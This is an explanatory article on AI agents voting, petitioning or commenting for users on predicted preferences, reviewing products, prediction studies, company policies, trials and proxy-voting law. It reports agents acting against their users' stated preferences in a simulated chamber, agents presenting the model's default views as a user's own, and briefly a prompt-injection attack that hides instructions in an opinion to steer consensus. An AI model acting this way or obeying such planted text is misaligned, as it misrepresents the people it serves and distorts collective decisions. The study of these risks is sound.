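# Should AI agents vote, sign petitions or file comments on predicted preferences?

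## AI agents, civic acts and predicted preferences

A civic act is something a person does as a member of the public that an institution counts or must consider, such as voting, signing a petition, commenting on a proposed regulation or giving a verdict as a juror. The rules for these acts mostly assume that a human performs them, and usually the same person whose name is on the form. AI agents, programs that can act through a person's accounts, have put that assumption in doubt. Some researchers now propose that an agent could perform civic acts for its user by predicting what the user wants. Whether that is acceptable depends a good deal on the act and on how much the agent decides.

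### What consumer agents can do

Unlike a chatbot, which only answers questions, an AI agent also takes actions. *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (Ortutay, 2026) illustrates the difference with an office email. A chatbot can help word the reply, while an agent could in theory read the coworker's message, work out what the user might want to say and send the reply by itself. An agent combines a large language model, which is a program that has learned to read and write from large amounts of text, with ordinary software that can open a browser or launch an application.

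Two products brought agents of this kind to a mass market in September 2026. Meta released Muse in the United States on 8 September. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), it can browse, fill out forms, send email, make purchases and negotiate, and it keeps working after the user closes the app. It remembers details the user mentioned only once and makes suggestions unprompted. Muse checks with the user before "sensitive actions" (Meta's examples are sending an email and making a purchase) and records everything it does.

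OpenAI followed on 29 September with Dots. The Japanese launch announcement, OpenAI's *dots のご紹介* (2026), describes an agent with its own cloud computer that connects to more than 4,000 apps and learns its user's preferences and way of thinking as they work together. On 2 December the company opened Dots to ChatGPT Plus subscribers worldwide. In one example from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a dot notices that a television its user bought a few weeks earlier is now $300 cheaper, looks up the shop's price-match policy and starts a refund request once the user approves.

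Neither company markets its agent for voting, but an agent that can fill in a web form already has the technical means to sign an online petition or send a comment to a government agency. If it also remembers its user's opinions, it can use them to fill in the form.

Proposals to use agents in this way go well beyond filling in forms. In AI Frontiers' *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* (2025), an excerpt from their book *Rewiring Democracy*, Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders imagine a proxy that learns a citizen's political views, follows every issue on the ballot and votes. They argue that voters don't have time to study hundreds of ballot questions a year, so legislatures decide most things based on very coarse signals from the public. If proxies studied the questions, the public could vote on far more of them, and in more detail than yes or no. Schneier and Sanders call the step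 from helping voters to voting for them far more speculative. Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford, makes a related argument in an interview with Gilson (2026), *A ‘Radical’ Lab Races to Study AI’s Impact on Democracy*. He says most people are too busy to attend school board meetings, so a small and rather extreme minority captures them. A "digital twin" that shared a person's values and monitored politics for them might narrow this gap in participation.

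### Five degrees of help

Much of the disagreement about these proposals comes from treating different kinds of help as the same. Suppose a city asks voters to approve a half-cent sales tax to pay for more buses. An agent could be involved in five ways.

1. Advice. The voter asks what the tax would cost and which routes would gain, and perhaps also which way to vote. The agent answers, and the voter marks the ballot.
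2. Carrying out an instruction. The voter has decided on yes and tells the agent so. The agent fills in the form.
3. Applying a standing instruction. Two years ago the voter told the agent to vote yes on every public transport measure until further notice. The agent reads the new measure, finds that it falls under the rule and votes yes.
4. Predicting and asking for confirmation. The voter has never said anything about bus taxes. From other things it has on record the agent concludes that this voter would favour the measure, prepares a yes vote, shows it to the voter and waits for approval.
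5. Predicting and acting unasked. The agent reaches the same conclusion and votes yes. The voter may read about it afterwards in a log, or may not.

Going down the list, the choice shifts from the voter to the agent. An agent following the voter's instruction can make only clerical mistakes, but one acting on a prediction the voter didn't ask for makes the choice itself, and the voter has contributed only data. An agent that takes a civic act in a person's name based on such a prediction is an AI proxy, and the question here is whether people should have one. Whether any election office would accept a ballot filled in by an agent is a separate matter.

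Even with standing instructions, an agent may have to guess what the voter wants. The bus measure, for example, is both a transport measure and a sales tax. If the voter has told the agent to support transport measures and oppose all new sales taxes, the instructions conflict. Unless the voter has also said which one prevails, the agent has to ask or guess.

Confirmation is the disputed case. In its favour, nothing takes effect until the voter approves it, just as when a voter copies a newspaper's recommendations onto a ballot. Against it, the agent has already picked the answer, and approving takes much less thought than choosing. This objection is stronger for long ballots, and the AI Frontiers excerpt anticipates ballots with hundreds of items. A voter who spent thirty seconds on each of 200 items would need an hour and forty minutes, while one who tapped "approve" every two seconds would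 finish in under seven minutes. The second voter seems to add little, if anything, to the agent's guesses. Confirmation looks much more like a decision when the voter is considering a single bus tax, with the measure's text on the screen and "no" as easy to press as "yes".

### Voting advice in 2026

Few Americans sought help from AI before the November 2026 midterm elections, and those who did mostly wanted advice. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a late-September poll of 2,140 US adults by the research centre AP-NORC. It found that 21% had used AI, or planned to, to learn about a candidate or ballot issue, 12% to find out how to vote, 10% to find out how to register, and 10% to decide whom to vote for. Even 10% of adults could include enough voters to matter in a close election.

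Chatbots' answers varied in quality. McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, reported on 2 November that chatbots were getting facts about voting wrong and recommending candidates. OpenAI had meanwhile connected ChatGPT to Democracy Works, which compiles voting information with state and local officials. According to OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), ChatGPT's answers link to official sources so that people can check them.

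That last feature only helps people who will still act for themselves. A voter who gets the wrong deadline from a chatbot can look it up, but if an agent relies on the wrong deadline without telling the voter, the voter finds out too late, if at all.

### Predicting a preference

A predicted preference is a guess, made from data about a person, at what that person would choose on a question they have not answered. The most direct data are past answers, such as how the person voted on earlier measures, if they have told the agent, or how they replied to a questionnaire. Websites that match voters with candidates after a few questions already work this way. An interview also gives the agent the person's reasons, and a language model can use the transcript to answer new questions as that person might. Demographic data (age, income, district, party) allow only a guess at what similar people tend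 to choose, so two neighbours with the same profile get the same prediction even if they disagree. Behavioural data are plentiful but ambiguous. Someone who rides the bus every day may want more buses, or may be too short of money to welcome a sales tax that would fund them.

The system uses such data to estimate the probability that the voter would choose yes, say 0.95, and compares it with a threshold to decide whether to consult the voter. In the version the AI Frontiers excerpt describes, the agent need not consult the voter if voting history and past conversations have "clearly indicated" the voter's position. If it cannot settle the matter with confidence, it asks. The voter can set it to ask more or less often. The agent can also practise by guessing the voter's answer to a new question and then checking with the voter, so that both learn how far to trust its guesses.

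Researchers have begun to measure how often such guesses are right, but even a high success rate means some votes will be wrong. Suppose 100,000 voters in the city let their agents act whenever the probability is 0.95, and the probabilities are accurate, so the agents are right 95% of the time. Then 5,000 ballots go against what the voter would have chosen. If half of these are false yeses and half are false noes, the errors cancel in the total, but 5,000 people still have the wrong vote cast for them. If all 5,000 are false yeses, the margin moves by 10,000 votes, because each mistake removes a no vote and adds a yes vote.

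Millions of people may use the same few models, so there is some reason to expect mistakes to lean one way. Hall told Gilson about a study of voting recommendations in Japan in which every model recommended the Japanese Communist Party when a user professed left-of-centre views. The major news outlets had blocked AI models from their pages, while the party runs a large newspaper with open archives. The models in the study only gave advice, but a proxy would also have to get from a person's general outlook to a particular choice on the ballot.

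### Predicting a choice and having authority to make it

Even a perfect prediction of how someone would vote would not authorise an AI agent to vote for them. In law, a proxy is someone whom another person has appointed to vote for them, and knowing what that person wants does not amount to an appointment. A woman who has been married for forty years may know exactly how her husband will vote on the bus tax, but that does not entitle her to fill in his ballot. If he stays at home on election day, no vote is counted for him, even if everyone knows how he would have voted. People can also authorise a representative who has very little idea what they want.

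A defender of AI proxies can reply that the user does authorise the agent, by telling it once, in general terms, to vote as it thinks the user would. This is a serious reply, but it leaves open whether an institution should accept a general permission in place of a particular decision, a question that the accuracy of the agent's predictions cannot settle alone.

An agent may also have no existing preference to predict. Many voters have no view on a bus tax until they have to vote on one, and they form it by reading or talking to neighbours. Schneier and Sanders cite Aristotle's idea of democracy as self-realisation and acknowledge, in the AI Frontiers excerpt, that political preferences do not already exist in people's heads for an AI to find. They add that a person who starts to believe the agent's account of their preferences could lose any conviction of their own. On this view, even if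 the agent correctly predicts what a voter would have said after ten minutes' thought, the voter has not done that thinking.

### What each civic act does

The consequences of a wrong guess differ from act to act, because institutions do different things with them.

The result of a vote binds everyone, including those who voted the other way. Where the ballot is secret, nobody can later find and correct a vote that an agent cast wrongly.

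A petition needs a set number of valid signatures to put a measure or a candidate on the ballot, and one signature more or less rarely matters. A signature doesn't decide the merits, and someone can sign because they think the public should have a say. Officials can find some errors by checking the names against the electoral roll.

US agencies make most regulations through notice and comment, a procedure in which an agency publishes a proposed rule and must consider the public's comments before it decides. The agency is meant to weigh the reasons and information in the comments rather than count how many are for or against. A bus driver, for example, might explain what a new rest-break rule would do to the night timetable. An AI agent that writes a comment unasked must predict the person's reasons and experience as well as their position, and must make up whatever it cannot predict.

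A verdict decides a case for particular people, one of whom may go to prison. Jurors reach it after hearing evidence that is new to them and arguing with each other, so a juror's past offers very little basis for predicting it. Jury service is also a duty, which raises the question of whether the law lets anyone delegate it.

Shareholders vote as owners, so their votes are not civic acts, but the comparison is useful. The AI Frontiers excerpt suggests that AI proxies may first be used outside government, to cast the votes attached to shares that investment funds hold.

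### AI companies' rules

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all publish rules on what people may do with their models, but none has an express rule on whether an agent may vote, sign a petition or file a comment for its own user. Their prohibitions on political misuse mainly cover deception and large-scale activity. A user whose agent signs one petition under the user's general permission has neither flooded anyone with messages nor impersonated a stranger.

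Some of OpenAI's wording could nevertheless apply to this case. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, prohibit impersonation, lobbying and election interference, as well as the automation of "high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without human review". Those actions include "submissions" that materially affect a person's rights, and the sensitive areas include legal matters and essential government services. The list of areas doesn't mention elections, but it is open-ended. If a ballot counts as a high-stakes submission, an agent that votes without the user's confirmation breaks the rule, but one that waits for it probably complies. Another clause forbids profiling people and "inferring sensitive attributes", with no exception for people who consent. Many privacy laws treat political opinion as a sensitive attribute, so the clause, read literally, might prohibit any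 prediction of a user's vote. OpenAI seems unlikely to have meant this, given what Dots does.

The policy does not define lobbying, the important term for comments. OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions* define a related term, campaigning, which covers messages at scale for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. The forbidden examples include fake voter letters and fake comments, but helping a person draft remarks that the person will deliver is allowed. Older guidance for an earlier agent, OpenAI's *Using ChatGPT agent in line with our policies* (2025), forbids users to conceal AI's role in a task. An agent that filed a comment as though its user had written it would arguably conceal that role. The guidance also tells users not to automate stock trades, but it has no similar rule about ballots.

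Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) predates current consumer agents. It forbids deceptive impersonation, misleading claims about democratic processes, and passing off generated content as purely human work to deceive. A comment written by an agent could break the last rule, but a vote or signature alone is very unlikely to.

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* comes closest to distinguishing instruction from prediction, though in a different context. The policy, which the policy tracker ConductAtlas dates to 12 November 2026, requires a qualified person to review AI recommendations in eleven high-risk areas, from medicine to housing. "Carrying out a decision a person has already made" is exempt. Voting and petitions are not among the eleven areas, so the requirement does not obviously apply to them. Recommending the outcome of a civil case is on the list, and Anthropic prohibits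 any use of its models to make or suggest decisions in criminal justice. Anthropic's *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy* adds that agents must not manipulate online polls or voting systems, spam government services or impersonate people without their consent. Anthropic holds users responsible for ensuring that whatever an agent does through a browser or a connected account complies with the policy, including acts the user never saw.

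## Trials of AI agents that vote or deliberate for a person

In 2018, before there were agents that could do the job, César Hidalgo, now at the Toulouse School of Economics, proposed giving every citizen a software representative. He called the idea augmented democracy. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) places it between representative and direct democracy. In an election, each party offers a bundle of proposals, and a voter who likes one party's tax plans and another's health plans must choose one whole bundle. Direct democracy would let the voter choose proposal by proposal, but few people have time to read them all. Under augmented democracy, each citizen trains an agent that reads the proposals and assembles a bundle for that citizen alone.

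Augmented democracy needs one agent per citizen, each under its own user's control, which is different from electing an AI. In the Japanese city of Tama, an "AI mayor" took 4,013 votes in 2018 and only 516 in 2022, according to Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo (2024), in *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy*. The researchers also want competing companies to supply the models, since people who can switch supplier are harder to manipulate.

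Schneier and Sanders's proxy asks its user when it is unsure. In the most radical version in the AI Frontiers excerpt, millions of proxies debate and vote in a single legislature. A proxy there can also ask its user to vote directly on the issues the user cares about most. This is a separate reason to consult the user, who may want to cast their own vote on abortion even when the agent is quite certain what it would be.

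Having an agent ask the user when it is unsure works only if the agent can tell which of its predictions are reliable. Suppose an agent would predict the user's vote correctly on 150 of a ballot's 200 questions. If it can't tell which 150, it votes on all 200 and gets 50 wrong. If it can identify 100 questions on which it is right 95% of the time, and is right 55% of the time on the rest, it can vote on those 100, get five wrong and ask the user about the others. Its predictions are 75% accurate overall in both cases, so users can't judge from average accuracy alone whether to let the agent vote unsupervised.

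In *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) define representation more formally. An agent must simulate a person's behaviour so that the group reaches the same decision it would have reached with the person there. The researchers trained language models to stand in for people in groups seeking consensus and judged the approach feasible. Their standard is demanding in a small group, but almost any single agent would meet it in a large election, because one wrong vote almost never changes the result. In that setting, the standard is a meaningful test only when applied to all the agents together.

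### The Brazilian study

Hidalgo and his colleagues have tested whether a model can predict what a person would choose, which is the first thing augmented democracy needs. During Brazil's 2022 presidential election, a website called Brazucracia showed volunteers two policy proposals at a time and asked which they preferred. The 67 proposals came from the programmes of the two main candidates, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva and Jair Bolsonaro. One pair, for instance, consisted of investment in clean energy, which both candidates promised, and a stronger subsidised pharmacy scheme, which only Lula promised. The data set holds 8,719 choices by 267 people, about 33 each.

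Gudiño and colleagues fine-tuned six language models, training existing models further on these choices. Each example gave a participant's profile (demographic details and political orientation), the two proposals and the one the participant picked. The training examples came from half of the participants, and the models then predicted the choices of the other half. In this main test, the profile was the only information the models had about a person, so two people with the same profile got the same predictions. This is less personalized than the agent Hidalgo had in mind.

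Random guessing gets half of such choices right. The best model, Llama 2, got 76.68% right, while GPT-3.5 Turbo, Mistral and Falcon got about 70%. BERT, an older and smaller model included for comparison, did no better than chance.

If people simply wanted whatever their candidate proposed, nobody would need an agent to choose between individual proposals. To test how well party loyalty alone predicts choices, the researchers compared the models with a "bundle rule", which predicts that a left-wing participant always picks Lula's proposal and a conservative always picks Bolsonaro's. The models were more accurate in 21 of 24 comparisons, one for each combination of model, political camp and programme. For left-wing participants and proposals from Lula's programme, every model was at least 80% accurate, against 71% for the rule. The rule cannot predict anything when both proposals come from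 the same programme, but the models were still right on 65% to 77% of those pairs. Their predictions therefore reflected more than party loyalty, although even the best model got almost one choice in four wrong.

The study also tested how well a small sample of participants could reproduce the results from all 267. The researchers gave each proposal a win rate, the share of its pairings that it won, and compared the sample's win rates with the full group's using R², on which 100% means perfect agreement. A random 5% of participants, about thirteen people, reached roughly 30%. When the researchers added a model's predictions for a fifth of the remaining participants, the figure rose to about 75%. With a 25% sample, adding predictions raised R² by only 7 to 10 percentage points.

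This result is promising for opinion polling, where a model could help pollsters learn more from a small survey. It gives much weaker support to AI proxies, which, unlike polls, cast people's votes. The 267 volunteers were not a representative sample of Brazilians, and the researchers make no claim about the country as a whole.

Two of the reported weaknesses would be serious on a real ballot. Some models changed their answer when the two proposals swapped places, and in some cases their answers for the two orders agreed less than 70% of the time. All six models also predicted liberals better than conservatives or centrists, and people with a college education better than people without one. These gaps remained even after the researchers balanced the training data between the groups.

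### How well newer models predict named individuals

The models in the Brazilian study are now old. Later studies have used stronger models and far more information about each person, but there is surprisingly little evidence that accuracy has risen a great deal.

The most quoted result comes from *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024). An AI interviewer talked to each of 1,052 Americans for about two hours about their lives and their views on social issues. The researchers then put each person's full transcript into a language model's instructions and had it answer 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, as that person would. The agents picked the person's own answer 68.85% of the time, compared with 27% by chance. When the participants retook the survey two weeks later, they repeated only 81.25%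 of their own answers.

The 85% figure is the first of these numbers divided by the second, so it does not mean that an agent would get 85 votes out of 100 right. Some of the shortfall is due to people's own inconsistency, because a person who changes nearly one answer in five within two weeks has no single answer to predict.

Interviews made the agents more accurate. Agents given only a person's age, gender, race and political ideology reached 71% on the same adjusted scale, while even those given only a fifth of the interview transcript reached 79%. Adding survey answers to the interviews brought a smaller gain. In the abstract of a later version of *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, agents scored 83% with interviews alone, 82% with survey answers alone and 86% with both, compared with 74% with demographics. A company that kept collecting data on its users would probably gain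 less and less accuracy from it.

A larger test at Columbia University, *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025), had more discouraging results. The researchers built a "digital twin" of each participant from answers the person had already given to more than 500 questions about their personality, abilities and preferences. They then brought the participants back for 19 new studies with 164 outcomes. The twins scored 0.748 for accuracy, where 1 is an exact match and a near miss earns partial credit. (On a scale from 1 to 7, a twin that answers 6 when the person answered 5 scores 0.833.) Random answers scored 0.629. A model with no personal information scored 0.734, and one with only fourteen demographic facts scored 0.746, which is statistically no different from the full twin.

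The hundreds of extra answers did improve how well the twins ranked people. The correlation between twins' and humans' answers rose from 0.145 with demographics alone to 0.197 with the full record, though it was lower on political questions. For example, if two similar people rate their support for a policy at 2 and 4 out of 7, a model with only their demographics might give both a 3, while the full twins might give 3 and 5. The twins have the order right but are still one point off for each person. That is progress for a market researcher, but a proxy that votes for someone has to get that person's own answer right.

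Park and colleagues found a clear benefit from personal data and Peng and colleagues found almost none, partly because the two teams measured accuracy differently. The questions also differed. Park's team used the General Social Survey, which is well known and overlaps in subject with the team's interviews, whereas Peng's team at Columbia deliberately included new experiments and materials. A new ballot measure seems closer to the second case. Peng's team also tried newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, but its digital twins performed best overall with GPT-4.1.

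*When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (Jia, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) supports the same conclusion, using data from a panel that has surveyed the same Dutch households for years. The researchers gave GPT 5.4, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 information collected before 2023 about 500 people, then asked the models to predict those people's answers to regular survey modules from 2023. The models predicted between 49% and 54% of individual answers correctly, compared with 48% for GPT 5.4 with no personal information. These figures are not comparable with the Brazilian ones because many questions had more than two options. Adding a search for the person's earlier answers to related questions helped most.

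Jia and colleagues also found that accuracy depended more on the question and the person than on the model. The models did best on questions that most people answer alike and on people with common patterns of answers, and worst on questions that divide people and on people with rare combinations of views. This is a problem for a proxy that acts alone whenever it is confident, because it may well be most reliable on measures that would pass or fail by a wide margin and least reliable on close ones, where individual votes matter most.

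### When the errors lean one way

Average accuracy also doesn't show whose views are predicted less well. The Columbia twins were more accurate for people with higher incomes and more education, and for political moderates. The twins also differed systematically from the humans they copied on issues that could come up on a ballot. They were more willing to pay taxes to improve healthcare, more favourable to regulating fees and surcharges, and more relaxed about algorithms in hiring.

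Prediction accuracy sometimes differs by party. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) compares three models on a question about vaccine safety. All three made larger errors for Republicans than for Democrats, 1.4 times as large for GPT-5.4-mini and 2.7 times as large for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Claude's predictions were off by an average of 1.62 response categories for Republicans and 0.60 for Democrats. On a second question, the differences between groups were smaller, and the most consistent one was by age. The Dutch study found no large gaps by gender, age or household type, but it did not compare political camps in that analysis.

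Accuracy that differs between the two sides matters more for voting than for most uses of AI, because it can reverse the result. If 450 of 1,000 voters want yes, 550 want no, and AI proxies vote correctly for 90% of the yes voters but only 80% of the no voters, yes wins 515 to 485.

| | Voters | Proxy votes yes | Proxy votes no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Want yes | 450 | 405 | 45 |
| Want no | 550 | 110 | 440 |
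| Total | 1,000 | 515 | 485 |

The proxies vote correctly for 845 of the 1,000 people (84.5%), but yes wins 515 to 485 even though voters preferred no by 550 to 450. The proxies turn 110 no votes into yes and only 45 yes votes into no, a net shift of 65 votes to yes. Each shifted vote changes the margin by two, so a lead of 100 for no becomes a lead of 30 for yes.

With the same 84.5% accuracy on both sides, the no side still wins, by about 69 votes. If the proxies are right with probability *a* for every voter, the expected margin is the true margin times 2*a* − 1, which here is 0.69. Equal error rates therefore shrink a majority but reverse it only by bad luck in a very close vote. Unequal error rates can reverse it however many people vote, so checking a system of proxies requires its accuracy for each side separately, which is hard to obtain if the ballots are secret.

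Studies that reconstruct election results from voters' profiles depend on the same condition. *Large Language Models as Implicit Sociological Models* (2026) cites benchmarks in which models get only 30% to 40% of individual survey answers right, and argues that totals can still be accurate if the individual errors are sufficiently uncorrelated. A correct total therefore doesn't prove that the system has represented any particular person. *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (Kumagae and Kaneko, 2026) compared real and simulated people across 100 survey answers each. In its main tests, all six models covered the range of real people less well than a crude generator that drew each answer separately from the survey totals.

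Agents' predicted preferences can differ widely from people's actual views in a real political dispute. In 2017 South Korea asked a citizens' panel whether to resume or halt construction of two nuclear reactors. Jang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, built 498 agents from the records of actual respondents, using their age, sex, province, occupation and party. Of the panel members who took a side at the start, 57% wanted to resume construction. Among the agents, the figure ranged from 29% to 89% depending on the model, and three of the six models produced a majority for halting. Several of the models were released in 2026, so the problem persists in recent models. A personal agent would normally have more than these five facts about the person it represents.

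The choice of voting rule might reduce the effect of some errors in AI votes. *Fair Voting Methods as a Catalyst for Democratic Resilience* (2025) starts from a vote in the Swiss city of Aarau, in which 1,703 of 14,310 eligible people took part, and considers AI votes on behalf of those who abstain. It reports that what it calls fair voting methods withstand inaccurate AI votes better than majority voting, and preserve more of the winning projects that depend on the abstainers. This is encouraging for ballots that select several projects, but the voting rule offers no such protection in a yes-or-no referendum, which has only one winner.

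### Thirty students and their agents

In 2026, a class at Stanford's business school tried something closer to a personal proxy. According to the teachers' account, *Training AI to Govern for Us* (2026), thirty undergraduates first voted yes or no on ten real shareholder proposals. The teachers did not tell them that their answers would later serve as a test. In class, each student then talked to an agent about how they would vote and why. The system saved information from the conversation in a file and added it to the agent's instructions. The agents ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, with no additional training.

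The students soon stopped giving their agents plain yes-or-no answers. After about twenty questions, one noticed that her agent kept returning to subjects she had already covered, so she asked it for ten questions it predicted she would find hard. Another told his agent to argue with him and test whether he could defend his views. A third answered five questions at length, setting out rules, exceptions and the evidence he would accept. A fourth had her agent read the newsletters she followed and write a "constitution" for her from them.

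On average, the agents matched their students on 62% of the ten proposals. The agents for the student who asked for hard questions and the one who asked for an argument matched them on all ten.

Ten votes are weak evidence about any one agent. An agent that is right only 70% of the time would still score ten out of ten about once in 35 attempts. The teachers put the odds of two perfect scores from coin-flipping agents at about 1 in 4,600, but these agents were more accurate than coin flips. If all thirty had a 62% chance of being right on each vote, about one class in forty would have two or more perfect scores. So some agents probably were better than others. It is unclear whether hard questions and arguments made them better, because the teachers picked out these methods after seeing the scores. The teachers say the test needs repeating.

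The 62% average is also hard to interpret. Random guessing would score 50%, but if most of the class agreed on most proposals, a program that gave every student the most popular answer might have beaten 62%. The teachers do not report how such a program would have done. A larger model might have done better than Haiku, although the Columbia researchers gained little by changing models. The test also compared each agent with answers its student had given before the training session, so a student who changed her mind while arguing with the agent would have lowered its score.

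The teachers report that on many issues they were not sure what they thought. Sometimes Claude put into words a principle that the person then recognised as their own. In one case, the agent inferred from a student's answers that he cared most about transparency, which he had never told it but agreed was right. At other times, it felt more as if Claude was doing the thinking for them. Someone who saw only the final vote could not tell which had happened.

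### The simulated legislature

The following week the teachers put the agents into a chamber, where they voted on the three proposals that had divided the class most. Each agent received 100 tokens, which it could offer to other agents for their votes. The agents could also make public statements. Once an agent accepted a deal, the software enforced it, whatever the agent later wrote. Students could watch their agent's reasoning on a screen but could not stop or redirect the agent.

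One agent sold its vote on the proposal its student cared about least, then spent the tokens on the other two. The student said this part of the run best matched his preferences, although nobody had told the agent to trade this way and the teachers acknowledge that it may have been a fluke. Another agent voted against every one of its student's preferences and gave no clear reason. A third abandoned its student's position on the proposal that mattered most to her. Many agents wasted tokens by paying other agents to vote the way those agents were already going to vote.

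The tokens were worth nothing outside the game, so how the agents spent them is weak evidence. But the exercise does show that a list of predicted votes tells an agent little when it has to bargain. The agent also needs to know how strongly the person feels about each issue, what they would give up for it and what they would never trade. The student whose agent abandoned her suspected that she had taught it her position but not how firmly she held it. *Training AI to Govern for Us* also mentions an Anthropic experiment in which agents for 69 employees made 186 deals over real goods, mostly to their owners' satisfaction. But the paper also cites research in which smaller models negotiated worse terms for the people they represented, who often didn't notice.

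Agents in a simulated debate may also influence one another less than they appear to. Jang and colleagues had their Korean agents discuss the reactors in groups of six for three rounds. The real panel's support for resuming construction had barely moved during its three-day session, from 59.3% to 59.2%. After the simulated discussion, support ranged from 31% to 49%, so all six models reversed the panel's decision. Support reached similar levels when the agents could not see one another's contributions. When the researchers told each agent its respondent's real starting answer, the final result came closer to the panel's, mostly because the agents stayed on the side they started on.

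### Habermolt

Unlike the simulated chamber, which was a classroom exercise, Habermolt is a public website. On it, people's agents discuss questions with each other, usually while the people are away. Joseph Low and Oscar Duys built it during a research fellowship, and *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. One of its topics is whether to ban social media for people under 15.

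1. Interview. The agent asks its user about their views, either in general or on this topic.
2. Memory. It writes what it considers worth keeping into a text file, which it uses in every later discussion. The user can read and edit the file.
3. Joining. On a schedule that the user sets, the agent looks through the open discussions and joins those on which it judges that it knows the user well enough. It then writes a short opinion in the user's name. The user can also send it to a particular discussion, and in that case it interviews them on the topic first.
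4. Ranking. Agents can read all the opinions and propose statements that the whole group might accept. Each agent ranks the statements. The site combines the rankings by the Schulze method, which compares every pair of statements by how many agents prefer one to the other and picks an overall winner even if the results run in a circle. When someone adds a statement later, the site places it in the middle of each existing ranking until the agent moves it.
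5. Revision. The user can change or withdraw anything the agent has submitted, and the site recalculates the result at once. A weekly email shows the user the action that another model rates most likely to misrepresent them.

Step 3 implements Schneier and Sanders's rule, since the agent takes part alone only if the agent itself judges its information sufficient. But the paper does not measure how often the agent judges this correctly or whether users agreed with the opinions their agents wrote.

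By late May 2026 the site had hosted 140 discussions with 159 agents and 2,404 opinions. Low and colleagues measured how similar the opinions within each discussion were, on a scale where 1 means practically the same content. Opinions that agents wrote on their own scored 0.745, and those from agents running on other people's software scored 0.747. Opinions that followed an interview on the topic were less alike, at 0.649. In one discussion, 36 of the 54 opinions that agents wrote alone opened with the same words. Agents with longer memory files about their users wrote opinions that were, if anything, slightly more alike.

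The opinions may be similar because the users agree, and only 33 of them came from topic interviews. Still, the pattern suggests that an agent that knows little about a user gives the model's usual answer and presents it as the user's. The interview questions can also sway the user's opinion. *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives* (Low and Duys, 2026) gives the example of a parent who leans towards a ban when the agent asks about children's mental health online, but against it when asked whether the state should decide what teenagers do online.

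The winning statements tended to be bland. The team compared Habermolt's method with nine others on ten discussions, using two language models as judges. Habermolt's winners were rated the most representative of the agents' views but scored only 2.2 and 1.5 out of 5 for being specific enough to act on. Statements produced by a single request to a model to write something specific scored 3.9 and 2.9, but one judge found them much less representative. Because the judges were language models, the comparison does not show what the users themselves would have accepted.

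Of 91 users whose agents on the site had submitted an opinion, only eight ever used their right to revise one. It seems more likely that most of the other 83 never looked than that they were content. Low and Duys, who built the site, point out that people have little reason to check an agent when the outcome doesn't affect their lives, and say that getting users to come back was at least as hard as representing them. Higher stakes might bring more people back, but would also attract people who want to win. Low and Duys acknowledge that someone could send in several agents, or make one argue a more extreme position than its user holds. Gudiño-Rosero examines a cruder attack, in which a participant hides instructions to the model inside an opinion. These instructions can amplify some views, suppress others or redirect the consensus.

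When users did correct an agent, the correction usually entered its memory and affected what it wrote next, but it didn't change what the agent had already written elsewhere. A user who found that the agent had misunderstood them on social media would have to find every related discussion it had joined and correct each opinion by hand, which would take longer the more the agent had done on its own.

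## Proxy voting in public elections

None of the agents in these trials voted in a public election. But people do vote on other people's behalf in public elections, and in the Netherlands about one vote in ten is cast this way. A supporter of AI proxies can fairly ask why a voter may send a neighbour to the polling station but not a program. Part of the answer is how much of the decision the voter leaves to the neighbour. The Netherlands, France and the United Kingdom, three of the few countries with proxy voting, have different rules on this.

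### Appointing a proxy

British voters need a reason to appoint a proxy. Buckinghamshire Council's *How to vote* lists the main reasons as being away on polling day, a medical issue or disability, and work or military service. Applicants also have to prove their identity. After the normal deadline, a voter with a medical emergency can apply until 5pm on polling day if a medical source supports the application, according to Newcastle-under-Lyme Borough Council's *How to vote*.

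In France, any voter can appoint a proxy without giving a reason. Under the interior ministry's current rules, *Instruction relative au vote par procuration* (2026), the appointment can cover one round of an election, both rounds, or a period of up to a year (three years for voters registered at a consulate). The voter normally has to show an identity document in person, for instance at a police station. Since November 2025, voters with a certified digital identity can complete the whole process online for any political election. Because an appointment can last a year, a voter can appoint a proxy before an election is called or its candidates are known.

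Dutch voters don't have to justify a proxy either, and most who appoint one never deal with an official. The voter fills in the back of the voting pass and gives it to the proxy with a copy of an identity document, as Government of the Netherlands' *Can I let someone else cast my vote for me* explains. Voters can instead request a written proxy from the municipality, but few do. The interior minister, Pieter Heerma, reported the number of proxy votes to the lower house in April 2026, in Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Tijs van den Brink (CDA) aan de Minister* (2026). Proxies cast 996,481 votes in the parliamentary election of November 2023, 716,963 in the European election of June 2024 and 991,649 in the parliamentary election of October 2025.

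### The voter's instructions

Dutch law is the most explicit about what the proxy must know. Under Staatsblad's *Wet aanscherping strafbaarstelling ronselen* (2025), an amendment to the Elections Act in force since January 2026, voters must choose the proxy themselves. They must also tell the proxy in time either to vote for a particular candidate or to leave the ballot blank.

While the bill was before the Senate, members of the party D66 asked how the rule would apply to a hypothetical woman who goes on holiday and gives her proxy to the man next door. The interior ministry replied in its *Nota naar aanleiding van het verslag* (Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties, 2025) that he cannot cast her vote if she gives no instruction, because he doesn't know which candidate she wants. An instruction to vote for "anyone but candidate X" is not enough. Neither is "party X" or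 "a woman from party X", because Dutch voters choose an individual candidate, although the ministry accepts that in practice people often name only a party.

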